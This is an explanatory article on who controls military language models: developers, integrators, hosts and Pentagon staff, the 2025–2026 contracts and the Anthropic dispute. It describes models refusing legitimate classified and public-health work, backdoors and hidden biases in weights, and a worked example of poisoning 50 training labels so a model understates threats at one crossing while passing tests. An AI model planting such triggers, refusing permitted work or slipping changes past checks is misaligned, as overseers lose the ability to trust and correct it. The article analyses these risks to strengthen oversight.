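# Who Controls a Military AI Model: How Developers, Defense Contractors and Government Staff Divide the Work

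## The companies, the agreements and the steps of the work

Most of the large language models that the US armed forces use began as commercial products. A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, summarize reports and write computer code. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI train such models and sell access to the public, companies and governments. Their customers include the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

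The Pentagon turned to these companies only recently. When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, through "homebrew" models from places such as the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense. Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026) reports that, by Mazol's count, 1.7 million people had used the commercial models by September 2026. The change gave the military more capable tools, but its own staff no longer build the models they depend on.

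That matters more for a model than for most equipment. An army that buys a rifle can take it apart, and the maker cannot alter it remotely. A language model may run on a vendor's computers for as long as the military uses it, and its maker may replace it with a new version several times a year. Control over the model therefore depends on who does each part of the work, before and after the sale.

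### Six steps from data to daily use

The developer, the company that trains the underlying model, starts by choosing data. Its staff collect web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives, remove duplicates and junk, and sometimes leave out whole subjects they do not want the model to learn. For a military version, they may add manuals or reports from the armed forces.

Training turns the data into a model. The model starts as a very long list of random numbers. The training software feeds in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next, and the software adjusts each number slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Mathematically, it minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct fragment. The value of −log p is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows large as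 p nears zero. After trillions of fragments, the numbers, called weights, hold whatever the model has learned. Training takes thousands of specialized chips and weeks or months of computing, so few companies can do it. Nobody writes the model's behavior down as rules, so nobody can check it by reading them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of selected examples. Developers use it to make a raw model helpful and to teach it which requests to refuse. It can also turn a general model into a military one. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that its work for the Pentagon would include prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", and the company already had a line of models for national security customers, Claude Gov. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can do it.

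The fourth step is testing and release approval. Testers measure how often the model gets things right, try to provoke harmful or false answers, and probe the security of the computers around it. An official then decides whether this version may go onto a military network. The wait can be long. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) is dated February 9, but staff could first use the tool on August 31, after what Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes as months of security testing. Part of that work covers the hosting rather than the model. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", and Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cleared Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. A model in a Level 5 environment could still give bad answers, so someone, not necessarily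 the same person, also has to judge the answers.

A model's weights are a set of files, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. The developer may keep the only copy, or place one with a cloud company or on government machines. In a sealed deployment, a fixed copy runs in an environment that the developer cannot enter. "Air-gapped" computers, which have no connection to outside networks, are a common way to build such an environment. An air gap only blocks network traffic, so a vendor's employee with a badge and a security clearance can still enter in person.

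The last step is running the model. Computers load the weights and produce an answer to each request, usually under standing instructions that the user never sees. A safety filter, which is separate software, runs alongside the model and flags or blocks some requests or answers. An operator can loosen or tighten the filter without retraining the model, so two users of the same weights may get quite different results. In a vendor-operated deployment, the developer continues to run the model, the filter or both as a service for the military.

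Developers repeat most of these steps for every new version. A model "in service" is a succession of models under one brand name, and approval of one version is weak evidence that a version released months later is acceptable.

### Who does the work

Several companies were involved in supplying Claude to military users. Anthropic trained the model. Palantir, a defense contractor, was the integrator and built Claude into the software that defense and intelligence agencies used on classified networks. Amazon Web Services was the cloud host and provided the infrastructure for Claude Gov. An analyst might use Claude only through Palantir's software and never meet anyone from Anthropic.

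The chain is shorter when one company is both developer and cloud host. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and owns a cloud business with government approvals. Kelly's *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (2025) describes the company offering the Pentagon its models together with its own AI chips, its data centers across the continental United States and air-gapped systems for classified data. The Pentagon then has fewer firms to deal with, but it also loses an outsider who might have noticed something odd, since the host's and developer's engineers work for the same employer.

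The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the central body on the government side. It sets AI standards for the department, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. It also buys AI. CDAO (2025) stressed that it had used its own purchasing authority for the 2025 awards, and gave its mission as speeding up the adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". Combining these jobs in one office is fairly common in government, but staff whose success depends on getting models into use have a reason to approve them too easily, so it matters whether someone outside the office can reject a model.

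Testers may work for the developer, for the Pentagon or for an outside evaluator, and those who work for the developer cannot check the company independently. Users are the soldiers, civilian officials and contractors who type the questions. They have no say over versions or filters, but they see the answers. They may notice a clumsy change, but they could easily miss a subtle one that alters the answers to a handful of questions.

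### The agreements of 2025

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's award had first been announced a month earlier. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps, such as searching files, filling in a form and passing the result to another program, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. The CDAO wanted these workflows for warfighting, intelligence, business and office systems.

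The Pentagon committed far less money to these agreements than headlines suggested. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), a daily list of awards, gives OpenAI's agreement a value of $200,000,000, of which the Pentagon set aside $1,999,998, or one percent, at signing. The sums were the same for Google and for AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company through which xAI apparently signed. At the end of March 2026, the contract-data site HigherGov still listed about $2.0 million committed to OpenAI, after an amendment that extended the work by a year to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar. These entries do not measure total Pentagon spending on the companies' models, since money may have reached the companies through other contracts, but they show that the agreements were small trials with room to grow.

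All four are "prototype other transaction agreements", contracts that fall outside most of the standard federal purchasing rules. Congress created this form partly to attract companies unwilling to follow those rules. Officials can customize the terms and change course during development, but they get less oversight of costs than under a standard contract, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The Pentagon committed over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, but GAO found that the department did not know to what extent these had led to production, because nobody systematically tracked the standard contracts that followed. The custom terms matter most for control. An outsider who knows the standard clauses of federal procurement cannot assume that any of them applies to OpenAI or Google.

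The terms of the agreements are mostly not public. Each official notice is a single paragraph with the sum, the place of work and one sentence on "prototype frontier AI capabilities". The notices do not specify who holds the weights, who may retrain them or who must agree to a new version. The day after the OpenAI award, a CDAO official, speaking anonymously, told DefenseScoop that the company would prototype workflows for "our hardest challenges" (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the applications were yet to be determined and could include all of the company's services. In July, the Pentagon again did not specify the missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025).

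The companies described some of the agreements' purposes in their announcements. OpenAI (2025) mentioned health care for service members, data on purchasing, and cyber defense. It required every use to comply with its usage policies, which, according to its spokesperson, at that time prohibited developing or using weapons. Anthropic promised to help anticipate how adversaries might use AI. xAI used its announcement to launch Grok for Government, a product line open to every federal agency. These announcements are not contracts, and a company can change its policies without the Pentagon's agreement.

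The awards were only one way for models to reach military offices. In the same announcement, the CDAO listed an Army workspace for language models, powered by the company Ask Sage, and several data platforms that already had models embedded, including the Maven Smart System, for which Palantir is the integrator. The same model could therefore reach two offices by different routes, with different people in charge of each.

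### GenAI.mil

The route to AI models that most staff know is GenAI.mil, a web portal for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to its roughly 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal's first model was Gemini. All the main military services have since adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred AI system for general office use.

- June 16, 2025: the Pentagon announces its agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and xAI join on July 14.
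- December 2025: GenAI.mil opens.
- February 27, 2026: OpenAI reaches a further agreement with the Pentagon, Fortune (2026) reports, as Anthropic's contracts collapse in a dispute over limits on use.
- About May 2026: the portal has had more than 1.3 million users, according to the Pentagon figures that the German broadcaster DW carries. New agreements with AI companies leave Anthropic out.
- July 2, 2026: the count is almost 1.7 million in Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).
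- August 31, 2026: ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026), describes the rollout.
- September 10, 2026: Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, says that about 90% of classified work has moved off Anthropic's models, as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).
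- September 24, 2026: the portal has had over 2 million users in a single week, by the account in Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

The last figure conflicts with the total of 1.7 million that Mazol gave two days earlier. He was probably quoting an old number, since the count was already 1.7 million in early July. Mazol also estimated that about half a million people used the portal nearly every day, which is a better measure of dependence than either total. He said the department would also put commercial models on its secret and top secret networks.

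Michael concluded from the Anthropic episode that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whichever company made it. With three suppliers on the portal, officials can turn to another if one fails or refuses. But having other suppliers does not give anyone else the power to stop a change inside one of them, such as someone at OpenAI altering ChatGPT.

### Counting the people it takes

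Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person or organization can both make a change and approve it. Bookkeepers have long used it to limit what one person can do unseen. In a careful accounts office, one clerk enters a supplier's invoice, a manager approves the payment, and a third person compares the bank statement with the books at the end of the month. A clerk who invents a supplier still needs the manager's approval, and if the two conspire, the third person may catch them. Separation of duties also catches honest mistakes, which are more common than theft.

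One way to measure such an arrangement is to count the people who would have to act together to steal money without being stopped or noticed. In the office above, that number is three. Without the monthly comparison it would be two, and in a small firm where one employee does everything, it is one.

The same count works for a military model. For each of the six steps, it is the size of the smallest group of people who could get a changed model into service without anyone else being able to refuse or notice. A "changed model" includes one with altered weights and an old model with a new filter or new standing instructions, because users get different answers either way. If one person or organization is enough, that person or organization is a single point of control.

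The count can be misleading if it includes people whose approval is only a formality, such as a manager who signs every form unread or a Pentagon official who approves a new version knowing only what the developer chose to report. To count, a person needs enough information to spot the change, and either the authority to stop it or the means to raise the alarm. The count can also be misleading if the people in it share a boss. If a developer requires three engineers to sign off on every change to its weights, the rule protects well against one rogue engineer, but not against an executive who can give orders to all three. The count therefore has to cover organizations as well as people.

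In a sealed deployment, the developer's engineers cannot touch the copy once it is installed. Control of the files then depends on who in the government or at the integrator administers the machine that holds them, and on who checks that person's work. One safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the files by a standard formula, which changes if even one weight changes. An inspector who recorded the fingerprint of the approved version can compare it with that of the copy in use. This comparison is no safeguard if the administrator is also the inspector, and it cannot reveal a flaw that was already in the weights when the model was approved.

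Access lists and approval logs would show how many inspectors a given system has, but neither the vendors nor the Pentagon publishes them. An estimate from contracts, court filings and press statements could be too low if nobody has publicly mentioned one of the inspectors, or too high if a known approver never inspects the system.

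## Who selects the data and trains the military version

Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it could influence how Claude behaved for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". The company wanted the court to remove the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, which Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) presented the point as a defense, since a company that cannot reach a delivered model cannot sabotage it during an operation. But if the brief is right, a developer has nearly all of its influence while its staff choose data and train the model, and the customer sees little of that work.

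### The data behind a military version

Most of the information in a model comes from general training data, the web pages, books and code that the developer's staff collect. They filter it mostly by software, because no team could read trillions of words. Customers rarely see this data, so the Pentagon receives a model without knowing in any detail what went into it. Outsiders can get material into the collection by publishing web pages that the filters let through. Flaws in the data can carry over into the model. Neither side in the litigation over Claude disputed that language models may reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

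Military data is the armed forces' own material, such as manuals, maintenance logs, intelligence reports and messages. Units collected it for other purposes, and much of it is useless for training as it stands. For example, a former military man now at Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, said in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) that when an aircraft changed its route, the reason was in a chat system and nobody was collecting it. Scale labels such material by attaching to each record a description that software can use, even for Pentagon projects that run on other companies' models.

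The people who label the records decide what each one means. For example, they may have to decide whether an aircraft turned back because of the weather or a threat, and the model then learns their decision as fact. The armed forces own the records, but a contractor's employee may be the last person to read them before training. One labeling firm may also serve several projects, so models bought from three developers may all depend on the same firm's interpretation of the data.

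Fine-tuning usually relies on examples that pair a request with the answer the trainers want. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) showed that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes. Trainers who want a military version to accept that request can give it examples of accepting it. The people who write those examples are therefore making policy, even if their job titles don't reflect it.

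Test data should be kept from the people who train the model, because a model that has practiced on the questions can score well on them and still fail on similar ones. Under the 2025 agreements, however, all four developers could receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", meaning standard sets of tasks for scoring a model. The same clause covers briefings on missions and threats, and its stated purpose is to inform the development and release of the companies' technology. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports these terms, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records.

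Sharing test tasks with developers is sensible if the Pentagon wants them to understand its needs. But it makes a high score on those tasks weak evidence of a model's ability. For stronger evidence, the Pentagon would need another set that no developer has seen, and if it has one, it has good reason not to say so publicly.

### When the developer trains its own version

Claude Gov is the best documented case. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov models through the platforms of partners such as Palantir. Anthropic designed and trained these models itself. Standard Claude may refuse to work with classified documents, which is reasonable for a public chatbot but seriously hinders intelligence work. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025) describes models that refuse classified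 material less often, understand defense and intelligence documents better, and know more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security. Anthropic developed them using feedback from its government customers and gave them the same safety testing as other Claude models.

The customers described the problem, and the developer chose the examples that would fix it. Those examples may not have included any real classified documents. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after vetting it for 18 months, but that until 2026 the models on classified networks could only read classified documents, not learn from them. Anthropic could have taught Claude to accept classified papers by training it on invented ones with the same markings.

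Customers do not always get the version they need. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for public health work. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against Anthropic, though the District Court found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. A refusal looks the same to users whether the developer chose it as policy, chose its training examples poorly or meant harm.

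The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was partly about training. In a March 2, 2026 memo, Undersecretary Emil Michael wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" and might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor is a model behavior that appears only on some trigger, such as a certain phrase or place name. The court's findings largely undercut the worry about degradation, because a deployed model is static and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a whole replacement.

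Hidden bias is the more serious worry, since it could already be in the weights when the model is delivered. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models".

The judge saw no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model and ruled for the company on August 27, 2026. A separate challenge under another law was still before the appeals court in Washington in September. The August ruling concerns Anthropic's conduct and the government's motives, and does not establish that sabotage during training is impossible. The government's concession also applies to the models from other developers that have replaced Claude on most classified systems.

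The developer also knows things about its model that the customer has to take on trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Michael in emails that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare, a judgment he based on how the company had trained and tested it. The Pentagon could run its own tests rather than accept this, and it held that a supplier should not veto lawful uses. But an official who has never seen the training data cannot easily tell whether such a warning reflects a real gap in the model's training or the company's views about war.

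Less is public about ChatGPT Mil, the version that joined the GenAI.mil portal in August. Fortune (2026) reports that users' data stays within the tool's own environment and is not used to train OpenAI's models, so a soldier's questions should not turn up in a later ChatGPT. OpenAI also loses a good source of information about where its model fails in military work, unless officials choose to share examples. The Pentagon's press release called the tool "tailored to warfighter needs", which could mean different weights, different standing instructions or just a different filter.

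OpenAI's classified work is harder to reconstruct. The Intercept obtained a contract version numbered P00003, under which OpenAI would test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document showed that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to a version P00003 on February 6, 2026. OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase about refusal rates. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document containing it looked like an earlier draft, and that the company had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

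A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The February 27 amendment, which brought OpenAI's services onto classified networks, still has the heading on Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

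The denials are probably accurate, since both parties made them plainly and a false one would be easy to expose if the final text became public. Still, somebody at the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses and had to ask OpenAI for it.

The released text does not make clear what the Pentagon was asking for, because it does not list the requests on which the refusal rate would be measured. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it depends heavily on which requests the tester picks. A minimal rate on requests to summarize secret cables would only remove the nuisance that Anthropic had dealt with in Claude Gov, while a minimal rate on requests to rank human targets would remove a safeguard. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards".

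The contracts suggest substantial contact between officials and trainers. All four companies agreed to "iterative refinement" of their models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, criticized engineers in The Intercept for "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon. But close contact may help officials control a model, because those who take part in refining it have some chance of learning how its trainers chose their examples.

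### Training on classified data

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was also discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified material. According to The Decoder's summary, a copy of the model and the classified data would be placed together in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, officials wanted to find out how well models performed with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. These were plans, and the account of who could see the data comes from one anonymous official.

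When an analyst pastes a report into a question, the model uses the text to answer, but its weights don't change. Training the model on the report changes the weights, so traces of the report remain after the files are gone. The trained copy therefore needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive report used to train it.

Training a model on classified reports also creates a problem among people who all have clearances. An analyst may have permission to read one program's reports but not another's. A document system can check that permission before it opens each file, but there is no equally dependable way to restrict access to part of a model's weights, so the analyst could ask an innocent question and get an answer that draws on the forbidden reports. One solution is a separate copy of the model for each group of readers, which multiplies the training, testing and record-keeping.

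If the developer's staff rarely see the data, cleared officials or a contractor such as Scale must select and label it. The developer's engineers would supply the starting weights and probably the training software. If the model learned something odd, they might have to look for the cause without being able to read the training examples.

The plan separates duties by giving the government control of the secrets and the company control of the model, but it limits each side's ability to check the other's work. In an accounts office with separate duties, the manager can see an invoice before approving it. Here, the officials cannot read the starting weights, and most of the engineers cannot read the data. A bad change on either side could go unnoticed, so the plan might create two single points of control where there had been one. The few company employees with clearances matter more than their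 number suggests, because they could examine both the model and the data.

### When an integrator adapts an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for others to download, so a contractor can fine-tune it without the developer's help or knowledge. Scale made Defense Llama, which it announced in November 2024, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy. Meta's terms had barred military uses until that month, when it made an exception for US agencies and their contractors. Scale offered Defense Llama only in government-controlled environments through its own platform, Donovan.

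Meta chose the general data, and Scale chose nearly everything that adapted the model for military use. Scale's selection sounds responsible, but a model trained on the law of war can state the rules without applying them reliably. It is also hard to see who could have checked Scale's choices, because Meta was not involved in the fine-tuning and most military customers knew less than Scale about how examples shape a model. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025, so it is now poorly placed to check Scale's work independently.

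Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes other companies that also fine-tune open-source models for intelligence, surveillance and command work, often to run on small computers near the fighting. One person interviewed said the startups "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". The same person argues that a local model 85 percent as capable as one in a distant data center is better if the connection fails. Iran's targeting of an Amazon data center in Bahrain lends this argument some support.

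However, a weaker model makes more mistakes where the connection is good, and the gains from military tuning are uncertain. According to Vincent, Michael said in September that soldiers on the Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. If he is right, a newer model may matter more to users than careful tuning, but he did not say whether the ChatGPT they used had received military training.

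DW reported that Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models, was among the companies that signed agreements in May 2026 for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's own staff could also fine-tune such a model if some of them knew how.

### When government staff do the training

Some government staff have already trained military models themselves. In 2024, analysts at the Army's Research and Analysis Center described three generations of TRACLM, a family of open-source models they had fine-tuned for Army work because general models handled the Army's vocabulary poorly. The government made every choice after downloading the original models. The center also built MilBench, software for measuring how much a model knows about the Army. People are uneasy when a company both trains a model and writes its test, but a small Army team may have no alternative, since few people in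 an army can write a good test of this kind and those who can are likely to be on the team.

The effort was the size of a research project, and the Pentagon has since backed commercial models. Its main portal, GenAI.mil, offers little scope for local training. One US official told Vincent in September that the portal had no API access. An API lets programs send work to each other, and it is the usual way to submit examples to a vendor's fine-tuning service. Without it, staff can write better prompts but cannot train the model. The official said that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

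In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue that the government should rebuild its ability to develop and oversee its AI systems, starting with the data used to train them. In their view, the military mostly rents its AI and so has limited control over the data pipelines that guide its decisions. They point to the Maven Smart System, which holds material from military sensors, data brokers and the open web on a platform that taxpayers paid to develop but Palantir owns. They accept that this change would bring inefficiency and upfront costs, and they do not want a complete break with commercial technology.

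The case for the military doing the work itself is strongest for data. No army can currently train a leading model from scratch, but an army can sort and label its own reports, which would be useful with any developer's model. This matters in the Pentagon's move from Claude to other models. Claude Gov's weights don't help OpenAI, but the Pentagon could give a file of good examples to any developer, if it has one and its contracts let it share the contents.

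Ukraine has gone further in this direction, with a different kind of model. In January 2026 its government opened the Brave1 Dataroom, named after the state's defense technology program. Approved Ukrainian companies can train and test models there on battlefield data, beginning with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets such as Russia's Shahed drones. The state gathers and prepares the data, the companies bring their models, and Palantir supplied the Dataroom's software.

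This arrangement gives the state an unusually strong position. No company could reproduce its wartime data, and many firms want it, so the state can easily replace one that dislikes the conditions. Several firms training on the same images may also notice a mislabeled batch that one firm would miss. But the arrangement depends on the models being fairly small. A startup can train a program that recognizes a drone but not a rival to Gemini, so a state with excellent data would still have to go to a handful of companies for a large language model. Even in Ukraine, the training environment relies on software from an American contractor.

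### One job of 10,000 examples

A hypothetical fine-tuning job shows where one person could interfere. In this example, an army wants a model to sort patrol reports into "routine", "priority" and "urgent".

1. Staff pull 14,000 old reports from an archive. They remove 3,000 that are duplicates, unreadable or likely to expose an informant, which leaves 11,000.
2. Ten officers label 1,100 reports each with the category that the model should have chosen.
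3. A technician sets aside 1,000 reports at random as test data. The other 10,000 are the training examples.
4. The training software takes the examples in batches of 20, so one pass through the file takes 500 steps and three passes take 1,500. At each step it adjusts the weights to make the officers' labels more probable. If the model at first gives a correct label a probability of 0.2, the penalty −log p is about 1.61. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11.
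5. The trainers run the finished model on the 1,000 test reports. It agrees with the officers on 930, or 93 percent.

Someone with access to the training file could find 50 urgent reports about one border crossing, half a percent of the examples, and relabel them "routine". Researchers have found that a small share of the training data can be enough to change a model's behavior. If it is enough here, the model will understate trouble at that crossing and work normally everywhere else.

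The test would probably miss the change. About 5 of the 1,000 test reports would concern urgent events at the crossing, so even if the model got all of them wrong, the score would fall only from 93 to 92.5 percent. That drop is smaller than the score's standard error from random sampling of reports, which is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000), or about 0.8 percentage points.

Rereading the examples works better. An officer who checks a random 1,000 of the 10,000 will almost certainly come across at least one of the 50 altered reports, because the chance of missing them all is about 0.9 to the power of 50, or half a percent. With a sample of only 100, the chance of coming across one drops to about 40 percent. Altered reports are also hard to tell apart from honest mistakes. If the ten officers accidentally mislabeled 3 percent of the reports, the larger sample will contain about 30 ordinary mistakes,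 and the 5 or so altered reports will not stand out unless the checker sorts the mistakes by place.

Deleting examples is harder to catch than editing them. If someone drops every report about the crossing, all the remaining labels are correct, and only a comparison with the archive would reveal the gap. The same comparison would expose an invented report, which has no original in the archive. Whoever does these checks needs access to both the archive and the training file. The checks have to come after the last edit, and a digital fingerprint of the file taken then, like the one for a model's weights, would show whether anyone had changed it since.

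The table shows who could interfere alone under each arrangement, assuming no checks beyond those that are publicly known. Real projects may have more.

| Who runs the training | Who could add, drop or edit examples alone | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, as with Claude Gov | A developer's employee with write access to the file | Colleagues; the Pentagon sees the finished model and perhaps never the examples |
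| The developer, in a government facility | A government or contractor employee who prepares the classified data | Another cleared official; the few company staff with access |
| An integrator, as with Defense Llama | An integrator's employee who prepares the data | The customer, if the contract lets officials read the examples |
| Government staff, as with TRACLM | A member of the training team | Another government office with its own access to the archive |
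| Companies in a state data room, as in Ukraine | A state employee, for every company at once; a company's engineer, for that company's model | Other companies that train on the same data |

A company that trains its own version may have no archive to compare with, since its staff may have written many of the examples. The army in the made-up job is better placed because it owns the originals. It could let a company do the training and still hold back 1,000 reports for testing, including a few hundred about places where a wrong answer would get people killed.

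None of this covers the general training data. Every arrangement in the table starts from a model already trained on trillions of word fragments, too many for any officer to review. A flaw from that stage would be in the model before it was trained on the 10,000 examples.

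## Who holds the weights and who can change a model after delivery

A developer can change anything in a model until it hands the model over. After that, its control depends on where the weights go and who runs the computers. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over this in two courts in 2026, and their filings describe in unusual detail how Claude runs on military systems as a sealed deployment.

### How the sealed copy of Claude works

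Most of the detail comes from sworn declarations by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The government offered no evidence against them, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted their account in August. Together with what is known of the companies' roles, it gives this sequence:

1. Anthropic trains a version of Claude Gov and supplies it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract.
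2. The Pentagon and the cloud host test the version. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
3. After officials approve the version, the host loads the weights onto its machines, and an integrator such as Palantir connects the model to the software that analysts use.
4. Analysts send requests. The weights stay the same whether the model answers ten requests or ten million.
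5. When the Pentagon wants a better model, Anthropic trains a new one, which goes through the same steps and replaces the old one completely.

Anthropic has to start again from the first step to fix even a small fault in the weights, and someone on the government's side then has to approve and install the new files.

Once a version is in service, Anthropic's staff cannot:

- open, alter or shut down the copy in use;
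- read the requests that military users send to it;
- read the scores of a small monitoring program that rates the risk of each request (the program cannot block a request or change an answer);
- see directly what the military does with the model.

Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. If an officer's request broke the policy, the model would answer it unless it had been trained to refuse such requests. The companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to the policy, however, so an integrator that ignored it risked a contract dispute with its supplier.

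Anthropic's declarations that it was powerless over these systems are probably accurate, though it had an obvious interest in making them. The Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and could have disproved the declarations with a single access log. Michael told the court that the Pentagon was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found any.

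They apply only to Claude on the Pentagon's systems, however. The commercial version, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in 2025, has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. The same company can be involved in a model's daily operation at one agency and not at another, depending on how each agency obtained the model.

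### What can change inside the sealed environment

The integrator can change a model's answers without changing its weights by rewriting the standing instructions, connecting the model to a different collection of documents, or letting it use a new program. An analyst who asks the same question in March and in June may therefore get different answers without any involvement from Anthropic.

A fixed model also becomes outdated as the world changes. If an enemy fields a new missile a month after training ends, the model has no information about it until somebody supplies a document or a new version. This decline comes from a lack of new data, whereas the "drift" that Michael feared would come from Anthropic spoiling the model by introducing new data.

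Anthropic cannot change the weights after delivery, but others may be able to. An administrator who can install an approved version can probably install an unapproved one. That person could copy the files, fine-tune the copy elsewhere and put it back under the old name. Unless someone else checks the files' digital fingerprint, the administrator alone controls which version runs. The seal also makes tampering harder to notice because it shuts out Anthropic's engineers, who know the model best and might have seen that it was behaving strangely.

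Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, did not need to address such administrators because the government had accused Anthropic, not Amazon or Palantir. As a result, the best public account of a sealed military model carefully describes what its developer cannot do but contains little about what the people holding the copy can do.

### The Pentagon's case in the Michael memorandum

The contract dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and accept the "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise label the company a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which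 lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Hegseth announced the label on social media.

Michael then gave written reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Some of Michael's reasons concerned the technology. He warned that a "black box" might contain hidden biases and backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines.

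His other reasons concerned Anthropic's conduct. In his account, the risk was manageable at first but increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It became unacceptable after Anthropic took the argument to the press and its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

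Anthropic's declarations largely address the fears that a model could be shut down in wartime or that its behavior could drift. The Pentagon can test each version before using it, though the declarations don't make the model's inner workings any easier to understand.

The approval role is harder to judge. Michael later said he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, and that Anthropic's leaders told him there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. With a sealed copy, the call would have been only a contractual duty, since Claude would have run the same way without it. Even so, the Pentagon had good reason to reject such a term, because a commander under attack should not have to choose between making a phone call and breaching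 a contract.

The complaint about military operations rests on one remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that supplies operational software. The administrative record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the lawfulness of the operation or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the label that the company did not object to the use.

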